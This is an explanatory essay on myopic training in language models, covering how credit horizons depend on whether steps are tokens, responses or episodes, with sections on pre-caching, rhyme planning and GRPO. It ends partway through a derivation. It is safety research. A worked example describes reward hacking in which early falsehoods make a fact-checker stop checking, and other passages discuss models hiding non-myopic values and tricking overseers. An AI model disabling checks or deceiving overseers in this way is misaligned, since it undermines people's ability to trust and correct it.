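# Step Size and the Meaning of Myopia in Language-Model Agents

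## Steps, responses, episodes and what myopia means

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Myopic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which each action gets credit only for its near-term results. AI safety researchers care about it because, if later events never add to an action's score, training never reinforces an action for what it sets up later, such as tampering with a test today to pass it tomorrow.

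Whether a language model's training counts as myopic depends on whether one counts steps in responses or in tokens. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and the model writes one at a time. Suppose a developer scores each response of a chat assistant on its own, and nothing after the response affects the score. This training is myopic if each response is one step, because no response gets credit for what happens after it. But a response may be twenty thousand tokens long. Within it, the assistant may try one approach to a problem, abandon it, sketch another, and introduce a definition early on that becomes useful only at the end. The single score covers the whole response, so training rewards this planning too, and an early token can get credit for effects nearly twenty thousand tokens later.

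### Policy, reward and return

The standard vocabulary comes from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's main textbook. An agent (the learner) interacts with an environment over a series of moments. At each one, it observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward (a single number) and enters a new state. It picks actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in every state. For a language model, the network is the policy. The state is the text so far, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next token.

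Their opening chapter, *Introduction*, names trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish the method. Delay is the one that matters here. An action can change the next situation as well as the next reward, and through the situation it can change every reward after that. So the agent's objective is the return, a sum over the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

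$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards weigh. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts 0.9, and the tenth counts about 0.39. With $\gamma = 1$ they all count the same, which works as long as the sum comes to an end. With $\gamma = 0$ everything after the first term vanishes:

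$$G_t = R_{t+1}$$

Sutton and Barto call an agent with this objective "myopic", and the safety literature took over the word. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a proposal from Google DeepMind that pairs short-sighted training with an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later, write the contrast as two rules for choosing an action. In lightly simplified notation, ordinary training looks for the policy

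$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j)) \Big] \Big)$$

and myopic training looks for

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_t, a).$$

Optimisation produces foresight through the expectation in the first rule, which credits an action with the value of the later rewards it made possible. The second rule has no such term.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. When the battery is low, the robot can keep searching, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home to recharge. Recharging earns no immediate reward, while waiting earns a can now and then. A myopic robot, with a discount factor of zero, therefore never recharges, even though a full battery lets it search, and searching is the best way to find cans. Myopia does no harm in tasks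 where each action affects only its own reward.

None of these formulas specifies what $t$ counts. The chapter describes time steps as "arbitrary successive stages of decision making and acting", and its examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school. In one exercise, Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels or whether the choice is free, and give no answer there. A discount factor of zero could be quite reasonable if the driver's actions are choices of destination, but would be hopeless if they are muscle twitches.

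### From token to episode

Several nested units could count as a step for a language model. The smallest is the token. Many models work through a problem in a reasoning trace before answering, and a reasoning step is a part of that trace, such as a sentence or a line of algebra. A response is everything the model emits between one outside input and the next, including any trace. A turn is one response together with the reply it gets from a user, a tool or an environment. An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the starting prompt to the final reward. It contains one response for a single exam question and dozens of turns for an agent that repairs software. The word *step* on its own means whichever of these units a training method treats as one action.

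Responses and agent tasks vary widely in length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Responses run from about 500 tokens for a school-level maths problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Agent tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use several hundred thousand tokens. One software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

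The effect of a discount factor depends on whether it applies per token or per turn. If $\gamma = 0.999$ applies once per token, a reward at the end of a 23,000-token response is discounted to about one ten-billionth of its original value at the first token. If it applies once per turn, a reward at the end of a 64-turn episode is discounted only to about 0.94 of its original value at the first response. Readers therefore can't tell how far-sighted a training objective is from a discount factor reported without its unit.

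### Action, reward, credit

Every training method has to specify what counts as one action, how often a reward arrives, and how far into the future rewards count toward an action's credit. These choices can vary separately, but discussions of myopia tend to conflate them, as if a method with frequent rewards must be short-sighted or one with a single final reward must be far-sighted.

Zhang describes two common ways of defining an action. Work on reasoning treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Work on agents treats the complete response as the action, and the environment's reply brings the next state. The choice changes the effect of a discount factor of zero, even when the model, the prompt and the mark are the same. Suppose a model answers a maths problem in one response and a checker marks it right or wrong. If each token is an action, there are thousands of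 actions, and the reward has to be credited back across all of them. A discount factor of zero would credit only the last token, and the model would learn nothing about the rest of the response. If the complete response is the action, a discount factor of zero changes nothing, because there is no later reward to ignore.

Even if we treat the response as the action, training still has to update the network through individual tokens, because tokens are what the network emits. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) calls this a "granularity mismatch": there is one reward at the end of the episode, but an update for every token. The paper separates the question of how much of the reward each executed action deserves from the question of how to spread that amount over the action's tokens. If the training code mixes up the two by averaging over all tokens in a batch, an action with a long response influences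 the update more than an equally deserving action with a short one.

*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both whole responses and individual tokens, and illustrates this with one episode of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp, and did it in three turns: go to the desk, pick up the book, use the lamp. Each response received an advantage, an estimate of how much better it did than the agent's usual behavior in that situation. The three advantages were 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. Within the last response, the method then adjusted the values for individual tokens, adding 0.421 for the word "desklamp", which brought that word to 2.296. These adjustments average to zero over the whole response, so they redistribute credit within it without changing its overall level. This is a single successful episode chosen as an illustration, so it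 isn't evidence of how well the method performs. It does show that both a response and a token can count as an action within one training run.

Games show that an agent can be far-sighted whether its reward is rare or frequent. In Sutton and Barto's account, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that also earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose. Reward arrives once, but every move gets credit for it because the return at each move runs to the end of the game. Their maze-runner gets −1 at every moment before it escapes, and it is still far-sighted because the return adds up all those penalties until the exit. Frequent reward does make short-sighted training workable. With $\gamma = 0$, the learner gets no signal about an action that brings no reward of its own, so a developer who wants myopia must find a score to attach to every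 step.

That leaves the credit horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count when training decides whether to reinforce an action. Myopic training sets it to the current step. Ordinary reinforcement learning also limits it, because the sum in the first rule above stops at $T$, the end of the episode, and rewards in the next episode don't count whatever the value of $\gamma$. In the textbook setting this is harmless, because each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. But all training of this kind is short-sighted relative to some unit, such as a step or an episode, so whether a method is called myopic depends on which unit the speaker has in mind.

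The horizon in the formula also limits only which rewards are added up, so the grader can still use knowledge of later outcomes when setting them. If a grader reads an episode to its end and then scores each sentence by how things turned out, later outcomes shape every score even when $\gamma$ is zero. Farquhar and colleagues note that their own short-sighted training method becomes ordinary training in the extreme case where the overseer plays everything out and does the usual return calculation by hand.

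Writing about myopia easily shifts between units such as steps, tasks and episodes. *Myopia*, an entry in an AI alignment forum wiki, describes the most extreme myopic agent as one that considers only immediate rewards, but its next sentence describes the perfectly myopic agent as optimising for "the current query or task". For the software-repair agent in Zhang's survey, the current task is 64 turns long. *Open Problems with Myopia* defines its agents by a time discount rate of zero, then tests them with a button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A reader asked whether "episode" was the intended word, since the post also discusses timesteps. The answer was yes, because the example deliberately lets one episode affect the next to expose foresight that would otherwise stay hidden. The test is sensible, but an agent could plan through an entire episode, press the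 button at the end, and pass as myopic.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

The credit horizon is a property of the training method and does not determine how far ahead the trained model looks. Myopic cognition means that a model does not represent or reason about the future at all. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and acknowledges that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

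A myopic agent can still plan, and the opening example shows the simplest case. Planning that increases reward within the same step falls within the credit horizon, so training rewards it. We should therefore not expect a model that is rewarded for each response to lack planning within a response.

A model may also look beyond the current step, for at least two reasons. First, forecasting the future can help with the present. This is useful even to models trained only to predict the next token, since the next word often depends on where the text is heading. Second, reward depends on a model's outputs, not on the computation behind them. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) raises the case of a model that responds myopically throughout training while internally holding less myopic values. As long as its responses match those of a myopic model, both get the same reward for the current step. The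 passage establishes only that this can happen, not how likely it is in practice.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* splits "myopic" into three properties. A model is cognitively myopic if it doesn't think about the future, value-myopic if it places no value on future rewards, and consequence-blind if it chooses without regard to the effects of its choice. A weather forecaster on a daily fee may have the second and third properties without the first. She thinks about the future all day, but she cares only about today's fee and has no influence on the rain. Setting $\gamma = 0$ aims at value myopia, with value measured per step. It gives no reason to expect that the model won't think ahead, and the post adds that a trained model may lack even the property its training was meant to produce.

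So the defensible claim for myopic training is about what gets reinforced. Farquhar and colleagues argue only that their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create for multi-step schemes, and they state explicitly that it does not guarantee that a model won't scheme this way. A model may still pursue things its reinforcement learning never encouraged if its developer has already given it a "character" by other means.

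### An invented example: counting false claims

In this made-up example, we chose the numbers so that the result depends entirely on the unit. An assistant receives a penalty of 1 for each false claim it makes. It can begin a response with one of three sentences, T, S or B. We hold its later behavior fixed, so each first sentence leads to only one continuation.

| First sentence | False claims in that sentence | In the rest of the response | In later responses | Total for the sentence | Total for the response | Total for the episode |
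|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 2 | 3 | **0** | 2 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | **1** | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | **3** |

T might be a true sentence that commits the assistant to a story it then has to defend, while in B all the falsehoods come early and the assistant has nothing to defend afterwards.

If the sentence is the step and credit ends there, training favours T, with 0 false claims against 1 and 2 for the other two. If the response is the step, it favours S, with 1 against 2 and 3. If the whole episode is the step, it favours B, with 3 against 4 and 5. The three cases differ only in the step, since the discount factor is always zero and the penalty for a false claim is always 1. Because the discount factor is zero, all three meet the formal definition of myopic training, including the last, which is ordinary training with the episode relabelled as one action.

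Sentence-level credit penalizes each later sentence for its own falsehood, but it never penalizes the opening for leading to those falsehoods. Over a real training run, the penalties on the later sentences would probably shrink the 2 and the 3 in T's row, which the example holds fixed.

If the count of false claims is accurate, episode-level credit always finds the option with the fewest, as it does in the table, and this favours long horizons. The worry behind myopic training is that the count may be wrong. Suppose B's later responses score zero because its two opening falsehoods persuaded the fact-checker to stop checking. Then the true total is unknown, and episode-level credit reinforces B for disabling the check. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Here the hack needs more than one response to raise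 the reward, so response-level credit gives B nothing for it.

David Lindner, a co-author of MONA, told Filan (2025) in an interview that an agent has many more ways to trick its overseers in ten steps than in one, so the smaller the stretch under oversight, the better, provided performance holds up. His comparison assumed "some kind of fixed ground truth step size". That assumption is safe in chess, where the rules define a move. No such rule divides a language model's output into steps, so the same stretch of text can be one step or twenty thousand.

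## Predicting the next token

In pre-training, the first phase of a language model's training, each step is one token. The network reads a stretch of existing text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Each prediction has its own loss, which depends on a single token, so pre-training seems as myopic as training can be.

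That is true of the network's outputs but not of the computation behind them, because later predictions reuse what the network computed at earlier positions.

### How a later error reaches an earlier computation

Most language models are transformers, networks that run every position of a text through the same stack of layers. At each layer, a position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that holds the results computed there so far. An operation called attention updates a position's hidden state using the hidden states of earlier positions, but never later ones. The hidden state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower" therefore helps predict the next word and can also affect the hidden states at every later position.

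Training works backwards from each loss through all the computation that produced it, and adjusts the network's weights to make the loss smaller. If the prediction at position 40 drew on the hidden state at position 12, part of the adjustment goes to the computation at position 12. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by pretending that each position has its own copy of the weights, although in practice one set serves them all. Write $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. The gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, is then

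$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve position $i$'s own prediction. The terms with $j > i$, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, make position $i$ more useful to position $j$. So the credit horizon for a hidden state extends to the end of the training text, even though each output is scored on only one token.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that a network will trade some accuracy on the next token for greater accuracy on later ones, and will use easy positions to prepare for hard ones. For example, the word after "The Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly "is", but interpretability research, which studies the computation inside networks, suggests that models start to retrieve facts about a noun, such as the tower's location, as soon as the name appears.

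### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

A hidden state that helps later predictions wasn't necessarily shaped by training to do so. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why it helps. Under *pre-caching*, training leads the network to compute features that are irrelevant to the current prediction but will probably help later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones later predictions need, so the network computes them without any training pressure to help those later predictions.

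To tell these apart, they trained transformers with the off-diagonal terms removed. A later position could still read everything that earlier positions had computed, but only through copies that passed no gradient back, so its loss no longer changed how the earlier positions worked. The weights that turn an old hidden state into something readable counted as the reader's own, and went on learning. Wu and colleagues call this myopic training, and they define myopic weights $\tilde\theta$ by the condition

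$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last slot holds the weights at the current position, and the other slots hold those at past positions. The condition requires that, with the weights at past positions held fixed, no other weights at the current position would predict better on average. The *myopia gap* is the lowest loss that any myopic weights can reach, minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. It can't be negative, because the second minimum is taken over all weights, including the myopic ones. A small gap supports breadcrumbs, and a large one means the network needs pre-caching to do well.

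Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to myopic weights, but the proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Real networks don't have such a loss, so the measured gaps are differences between two training runs and only estimate the quantity in the definition.

The gap can also be small when there is a lot of pre-caching, if the network gives up a lot of accuracy now and gains only slightly more later. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the *local myopia bonus*. They freeze an ordinary model and train another network to use its hidden states from all past positions purely to predict the next token. Any improvement over the ordinary model is accuracy that the ordinary model was sacrificing.

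#### A task that rewards preparation

The first experiment used an artificial task. At each position $n$ the network received a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$ that came up 1 with probability $p$. It had to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network has to repeat $x_n$ if the coin shows 0, and add up ten sines that depend on the ten previous inputs if it shows 1. The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ doesn't help at position $n$, so a network has no reason to compute it there except for use at later positions. The transformers had two layers, so a network that computes each sine as its input arrives only has to add ten stored numbers in the second layer. A network that waits must compute and add all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder at the same size.

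Wu and colleagues report the loss divided by $p$. On this scale, a network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Probability that the sines are needed | Myopic training | Ordinary training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 | about 11 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 | about 60 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 | about 340 |
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 | about 170 |

The myopic networks did barely better than outputting zero, and at $p = 1$ they did no better. A linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the hidden state) could recover $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer of the ordinary networks. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

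In the first row, $p = 0.01$, so there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, yet the ordinary network learned to compute it anyway. But the network has almost nothing else to do when the coin shows 0, so preparing barely interferes with its current prediction. The task shows that next-token losses can produce pre-caching when preparing does little harm to the current prediction and waiting does great harm to later ones. It doesn't measure how often ordinary text meets these conditions.

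#### Ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, a gap of 0.12, which means the myopic network put roughly 11% less probability on the correct token, on a geometric average. A network with the same architecture that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so reading them lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic network kept about 94% of that benefit, though nothing had trained its earlier positions to help its later ones. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so the ordinary model was sacrificing very little. At this size, most of the evidence favours breadcrumbs.

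The loss at each position is consistent with a small amount of pre-caching. The myopic model had the lower loss at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, and the higher loss once the preceding text was longer. The training passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't detect preparation for tokens further away than that.

Wu and colleagues took Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each model further in both ways on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap in loss between the two grew with model size. These runs started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary pre-training, so they measure the effect of switching to myopic training late. A short further run may leave old pre-caching in place or disrupt a network that relied on it,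 so these gaps are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 figure.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal comparison at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that found the same trend as Wu and colleagues. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, which matters because settings chosen for one could handicap the other. The myopic model performed almost as well as the ordinary one at 117 million parameters, but the gap widened as the models grew. The post gives no figures, calls the experiments preliminary and cautions against treating them as strong evidence, so they support little beyond the direction of the trend.

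The gap between ordinary and myopic networks was much larger on arithmetic than on prose. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized networks to multiply four-digit by eight-digit numbers, the ordinary network got 99% of problems exactly right and the myopic one got 26%. They also padded five-digit numbers to ten digits with zeros, which add no information but give a network more positions at which to compute. Padding improved the ordinary network, while the myopic network's accuracy on the hardest problems dropped from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network was working on the product at the zeros, and that the myopic one did worse because its training did not reward this and because the relevant digits were harder to locate in a longer input. The gap therefore depends on the task as well as the network, and a figure measured on web passages is a poor guide to the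 gap in mathematics.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the task using a different method. It measures how much information a model's computation before its first output carries about the tokens that follow. On text from an artificial grammar, this information mainly concerned the next few tokens and decayed after that, but on path-finding problems it stayed high for tokens further ahead. This was also true of models trained only on next-token loss.

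A network can also compute something useless at a given position because it uses the same weights at every position. If training strengthens a computation because it helps at one position, that computation will also run at others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls this circuit sharing and splits the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. A feature that seems useless at its position is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the network is preparing for later tokens. Experiments that remove the off-diagonal gradient terms provide stronger evidence because they intervene on the training signal.

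### Three senses of myopia at the scale of a token

Cognitive myopia, value myopia and consequence-blindness, introduced above with the weather forecaster, have to be assessed separately for pre-training. As explained above, pre-training is not cognitively myopic. A network predicting the next move in a chess game, for instance, benefits from working out how the opponent could reply. If the value in question is prediction accuracy, pre-training is not value-myopic either, because of the gradients through attention, which Wu and colleagues remove.

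Pre-training is consequence-blind, however. The text already exists, so a prediction can't change which token comes next. Suppose that texts beginning with 0 always continue predictably and texts beginning with 1 continue unpredictably. A network that could steer towards the predictable texts would predict 0 too often. Pre-training penalizes this, because overpredicting 0 raises the loss on texts that begin with 1 and doesn't make later tokens any easier to predict.

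A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a toy model that separates this from value myopia. One part of a network must output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a second part, too small to calculate Fibonacci numbers from scratch, must then output the eleventh. If the two parts could cooperate, the first might output 55.0000000000034, storing the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that the second only had to add the two. Training never produces this trick, because the second part receives the true 55 from the training text whatever the first part outputs, and the extra decimals make the first answer less accurate. But if both parts share an earlier component, training shapes that component to help both. Pre-training therefore rewards storing useful information in hidden states but not in the output.

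This independence weakens when training text comes from language models, because the data then partly depends on what such models write. According to the post, the effect is unclear both in theory and in practice.

### If the scoring rule is proper, is there anything to trade?

There is a mathematical objection to the idea that a language model could compromise on the next token for the sake of later ones. The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For the next token, those are $P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$. A forecaster scored on the next twenty tokens together would also do best by reporting the truth, and the chain rule of probability says that the two truths are the same thing:

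$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum of next-token losses, which is the loss on the whole text. The best predictor of each token is therefore also the best predictor of the sequence.

The argument is correct for an ideal predictor. For any given beginning of a text, the expected loss is the sum of an irreducible part, set by how uncertain the next token is, and a penalty that is zero only if the forecast matches the true probabilities. If the predictor can choose its forecast for each beginning separately, it can bring every penalty to zero at once, without giving up accuracy on one token to gain it on another.

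The result applies to forecasts, not to generating text by always choosing the most likely token. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Always choosing the most likely token selects A and produces a sequence with probability 0.3. The most likely sequence under the same forecasts starts with B and has probability 0.4.

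A real network can't choose its forecasts separately, because the same limited weights and hidden state produce all of them. Suppose a hidden state has room for one more feature. Feature A would lower the loss at this position by 0.1, and feature B would lower the loss ten tokens later by 0.3. Ordinary training favours B, even though the current prediction is slightly worse, while myopic training favours A. With unlimited room, the network could store both. In the discussion under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a reader asked whether a network with infinite capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the current token, and the replies attributed the sacrifice to capacity constraints.

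Wu and colleagues measure the effects of limited capacity at the present position and at later positions separately. A sacrifice occurs only if the present position has too little capacity, and the local myopia bonus detects this. The myopia gap requires only that the later position can't redo the earlier work. In the sine task, a myopic network fails because ten sines are too much for one layer to compute, even if earlier positions have capacity to spare. With unlimited computation at every position, the later one could recover everything from the original tokens and the gap would vanish.

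The gap grows with model size, even though larger models have more capacity. One possible explanation is that larger models learn features that take many layers to compute, and a later position has too few layers left to rebuild them from the raw text. The experiments don't test this.

### Planned rhymes

The chain rule also shows why looking ahead can improve a next-token forecast. Take a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The probability of the next word is an average over possible endings:

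$$P(\text{next word}) = \sum_{e} P(\text{line ends in } e)\; P(\text{next word} \mid \text{line ends in } e)$$

A line of verse that will end in "rabbit" is likely to include a comparison such as "like a" just before it, while other wordings are more likely if the line will end in "habit". Poets often pick the rhyme early, so guessing it early can help a network predict the words that lead up to it.

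Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote rhyming lines word by word without much forethought, but in 2025 they reported evidence against this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained a second, more interpretable network to break the model's computation into features, internal patterns that researchers can often label with a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's the plan?*. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, the team found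 such features in only about half of the poems they examined, according to Jacopin (2026) in *Planning or Improvisation?*.

This is strong causal evidence about one model. But Claude 3.5 Haiku received further training after pre-training, so the experiment can't establish that next-token prediction alone produces rhyme planning. The model is also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Several groups have instead looked for rhyme planning in open models.

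Maar and colleagues found evidence of rhyme planning in many language models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, which have had no training as assistants. For each pair of rhymes, they computed the average difference between the hidden states at the ends of lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added it at a single token. The model then usually switched to the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. To check whether the middle of the line had changed too, they removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to complete the rest. The model still produced the new rhyme more often than chance. Assistant-trained versions scored higher than base versions, but both showed the effect.

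In most of these models, the intervention worked at the last word of the first line. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two Google models, responded strongly at the line break. The last word sets the rhyme, so changing the hidden state there might make the network represent the first line as ending in a different sound. The network could then look up that sound when it reaches the end of the second line, so a network that improvises its rhymes would respond in the same way.

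Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test, which counts something as planning only if an internal representation causes the later word (forward planning) and also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits it (backward planning). The Qwen-3 models they studied, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan, then attended back to the first line near the end to get the rhyme sound. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new lead-up made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lead-up did. Their test left the first line available to the model, whereas Maar and colleagues removed it, which may account for part of the disagreement.

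Hanna and Ameisen did find backward planning over a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, and switching off its features for the planned word made it less reliable.

A hidden state can also contain a rhyme that the network never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this shifted up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme. In the other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had almost no effect. Much of the information at the line break therefore goes unused, and size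 alone doesn't determine whether a model plans there.

Jacopin's results for small models are also negative. In models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, replacing the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because the paper estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger.

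Pre-training may be part of the reason planning appears late. During pre-training, the network always continues from the true text, a practice called teacher forcing. If it fails to predict "accountant" in advance and outputs "a", it is penalized for that one mistake but still continues from the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may increase that pressure, because the model then has to continue from whatever it wrote.

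## One reward for a whole response

In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own text, so an early token affects which tokens come later. Usually the model writes a complete response and then receives one reward for all of it. In preference training, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which one a reader would prefer. When answers can be checked, a program determines the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the model's code against tests.

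Unlike pre-training, training with one reward for a whole response is not consequence-blind. A model that reads its own output can write down an intermediate result, use it later, and get credit for both steps if the final answer is right. Reasoning traces contain many such notes.

### How GRPO assigns credit

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The simplest model in the account, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked answers. For each question, the training runs like this:

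1. The model writes a group of $G$ responses. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$. For R1-Zero, this was a score for the correct answer plus a score for the required format, with equal weight.
3. The training code compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

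4. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$.
5. The code adjusts the network's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and we ignore the format score. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A false start gets +1.73 if the model recovers from it and −0.58 if it doesn't, because GRPO doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. A good opening is favored only on average, because it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning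 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods because each response's advantage depends on the other responses.

The fifth item in the list also has a brake. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing the response. In *DeepSeekMath*, each token then contributes

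$$L_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\; 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ A_i\,\max(\rho_{i,t},\; 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average of these contributions, first over the $T_i$ tokens of each response and then over the group. The ratio is "clipped" at $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, so moving it beyond these limits can't increase a token's contribution further. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the contribution of a token with a positive advantage stops growing once the token's probability has risen by 20%. The full objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier reference copy of the model.

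DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 updates, each on 512 responses. It capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that, so a single reward could determine the credit for as many as 65,536 tokens.

The reward doesn't have to depend directly on all of those tokens. When DeepSeek later trained the full R1 model on general requests, its reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. GRPO still applies the resulting advantage to every token in the response, so a sentence early in the trace gets credit for its effect on a summary written thousands of tokens later.

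### One update, two descriptions

GRPO fits both the formal definition of myopic training and the definition of training with the longest possible horizon.

A model writes a response one token at a time, so the probability of the response $o$ to a question $q$ is a product of token probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

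Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $o_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Now treat the complete response as one action. The state is the question, the action is $o$, the reward is $r(o)$, and nothing follows. Training should increase the expected reward, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \,\big]$$

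because $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. A discount factor would have nothing to discount here, so we can set it to zero, and this is then myopic training by the textbook definition.

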